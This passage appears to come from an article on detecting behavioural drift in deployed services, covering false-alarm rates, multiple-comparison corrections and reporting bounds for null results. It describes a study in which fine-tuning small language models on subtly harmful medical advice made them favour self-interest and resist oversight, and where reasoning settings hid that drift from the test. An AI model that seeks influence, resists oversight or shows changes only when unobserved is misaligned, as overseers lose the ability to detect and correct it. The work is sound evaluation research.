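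| MMD | 0 | 0% | None | 0% | None |

Singh uses "true positive rate" for the share of drift days with an alarm, which is different from the chance of detecting the drift at all. For the 5-year shift, KS raised an alarm on 30% of days in each of the five runs, so it detected the drift every time.

LSDD seems slightly faster than KS for that shift (7.0 days against 7.4). If the drift period was ten days, however, LSDD's average of 8% and the published spread imply that it never raised an alarm in two of the five runs. The 7.0-day figure would then cover only the other three runs, the same distortion that made detector A look fast. PSI was faster than both, but it had eight times as many false-alarm days.

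Singh also applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted 5% among the 14 features in the data. He reports that it greatly reduced false alarms and somewhat reduced detection, but his detailed results do not support this. The false-alarm counts are the same with and without the correction at every batch size, and the drift results cover only the uncorrected test.

The software may already have corrected the KS test for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level, one for each feature, would raise a false alarm on about half of all days, but the KS test raised one on only 0.2 days in 30. The stated 0.7% is also wrong, because 5% divided by 14 is 0.36%.

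The loss of power from the correction therefore has to be calculated from theory. For a one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level, lowering the level to 0.36% reduces power to about 42%. Restoring 80% power takes about twice as much data. The drift in Singh's experiment was also gradual and did not stop, so the experiment does not show how any of the five detectors would perform on a burst.

### Reporting "no drift"

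A detector can raise no alarm even when behaviour has changed, so a report of "no drift" should give the largest change that could have gone undetected. The rule of three gives this limit for a behaviour that never appeared in the sample, and a confidence interval gives it for an average.

Suppose that exactly 80% of the example service's 15,000 graded outputs passed over 30 days, and that the operator knows the baseline exactly. The standard error is 0.33 percentage points, so at 95% confidence the pass rate fell by at most

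$$1.645 \times 0.33 \approx 0.54 \text{ points}$$

If affected outputs pass 40% of the time, they made up at most 1.3% of all outputs on average. If they pass 70% of the time, the limit rises to 5.4%, because a milder fault can affect more outputs without lowering the average pass rate any further.

The same monthly result is compatible with a one-day burst that affected 40% of outputs, so a monthly average alone cannot rule out a short fault. A daily check would almost certainly have caught a burst that large. With an alarm set at three standard errors, the check has an 80% chance of catching a one-day burst that affects about 18% of outputs, and a lower chance of catching smaller ones. The operator should therefore report separate limits for lasting changes and for bursts, and state how severe it assumed the fault to be.

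### An instrument that states its resolution

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, October 2026) applies this kind of reporting to language models. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight, each in six wordings. He added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

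He then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice varied from 0% to 100% across versions, and the rest were correct. The version trained only on correct answers served as a matched control, which was needed because fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

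Each version of the model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers came from chance. On the self-interest questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the 5% expected when nothing has changed.

The smallest drift that the instrument detects with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

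The smallest detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these minimums would take four times as many questions.

Resolution describes the test before anyone sees the result. After a null result, Kaplan reports a bound, which is the end of the 90% confidence interval further from zero. In the table, a negative difference means that answers to the self-interest questions were less aligned.

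| Comparison | Difference in points | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful training against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, correct advice against the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |

A report without bounds would list all three as "no drift", although the second could hide a fall of 9 points. Even the first bound is slightly too narrow, because it leaves out differences of up to 3 points between the servers that ran the models.

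A bound also applies only to the settings tested. The Qwen version trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged when it reasoned, but its self-interest score fell by 30 points when Kaplan switched reasoning off. In a separate experiment, where he capped the number of reasoning tokens, its drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens. For the version trained only on harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning hid a smaller share of the drift, reducing the measured drift from 40 points to 20.

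The reasons remain uncertain. Reasoning made even the control version more aligned, which left less room for differences, but this can explain only part of a 30-point gap. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though Kaplan treats that result as exploratory.

Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If a service did so only at busy hours, a lasting change in the model that showed only with reduced reasoning could look intermittent to users. Repeating a test with full reasoning would not reveal the change, so the injected streams and the null report both need to cover every setting that users encounter.

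Averaging can likewise hide a change confined to one behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

The instrument compares fixed versions of a model, so there is no onset from which to measure a delay. It is also too coarse for rare behaviours. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Correlation between different wordings of the same question increased the variance of his comparisons by a factor of up to three, which could raise the number needed to about 12,000.
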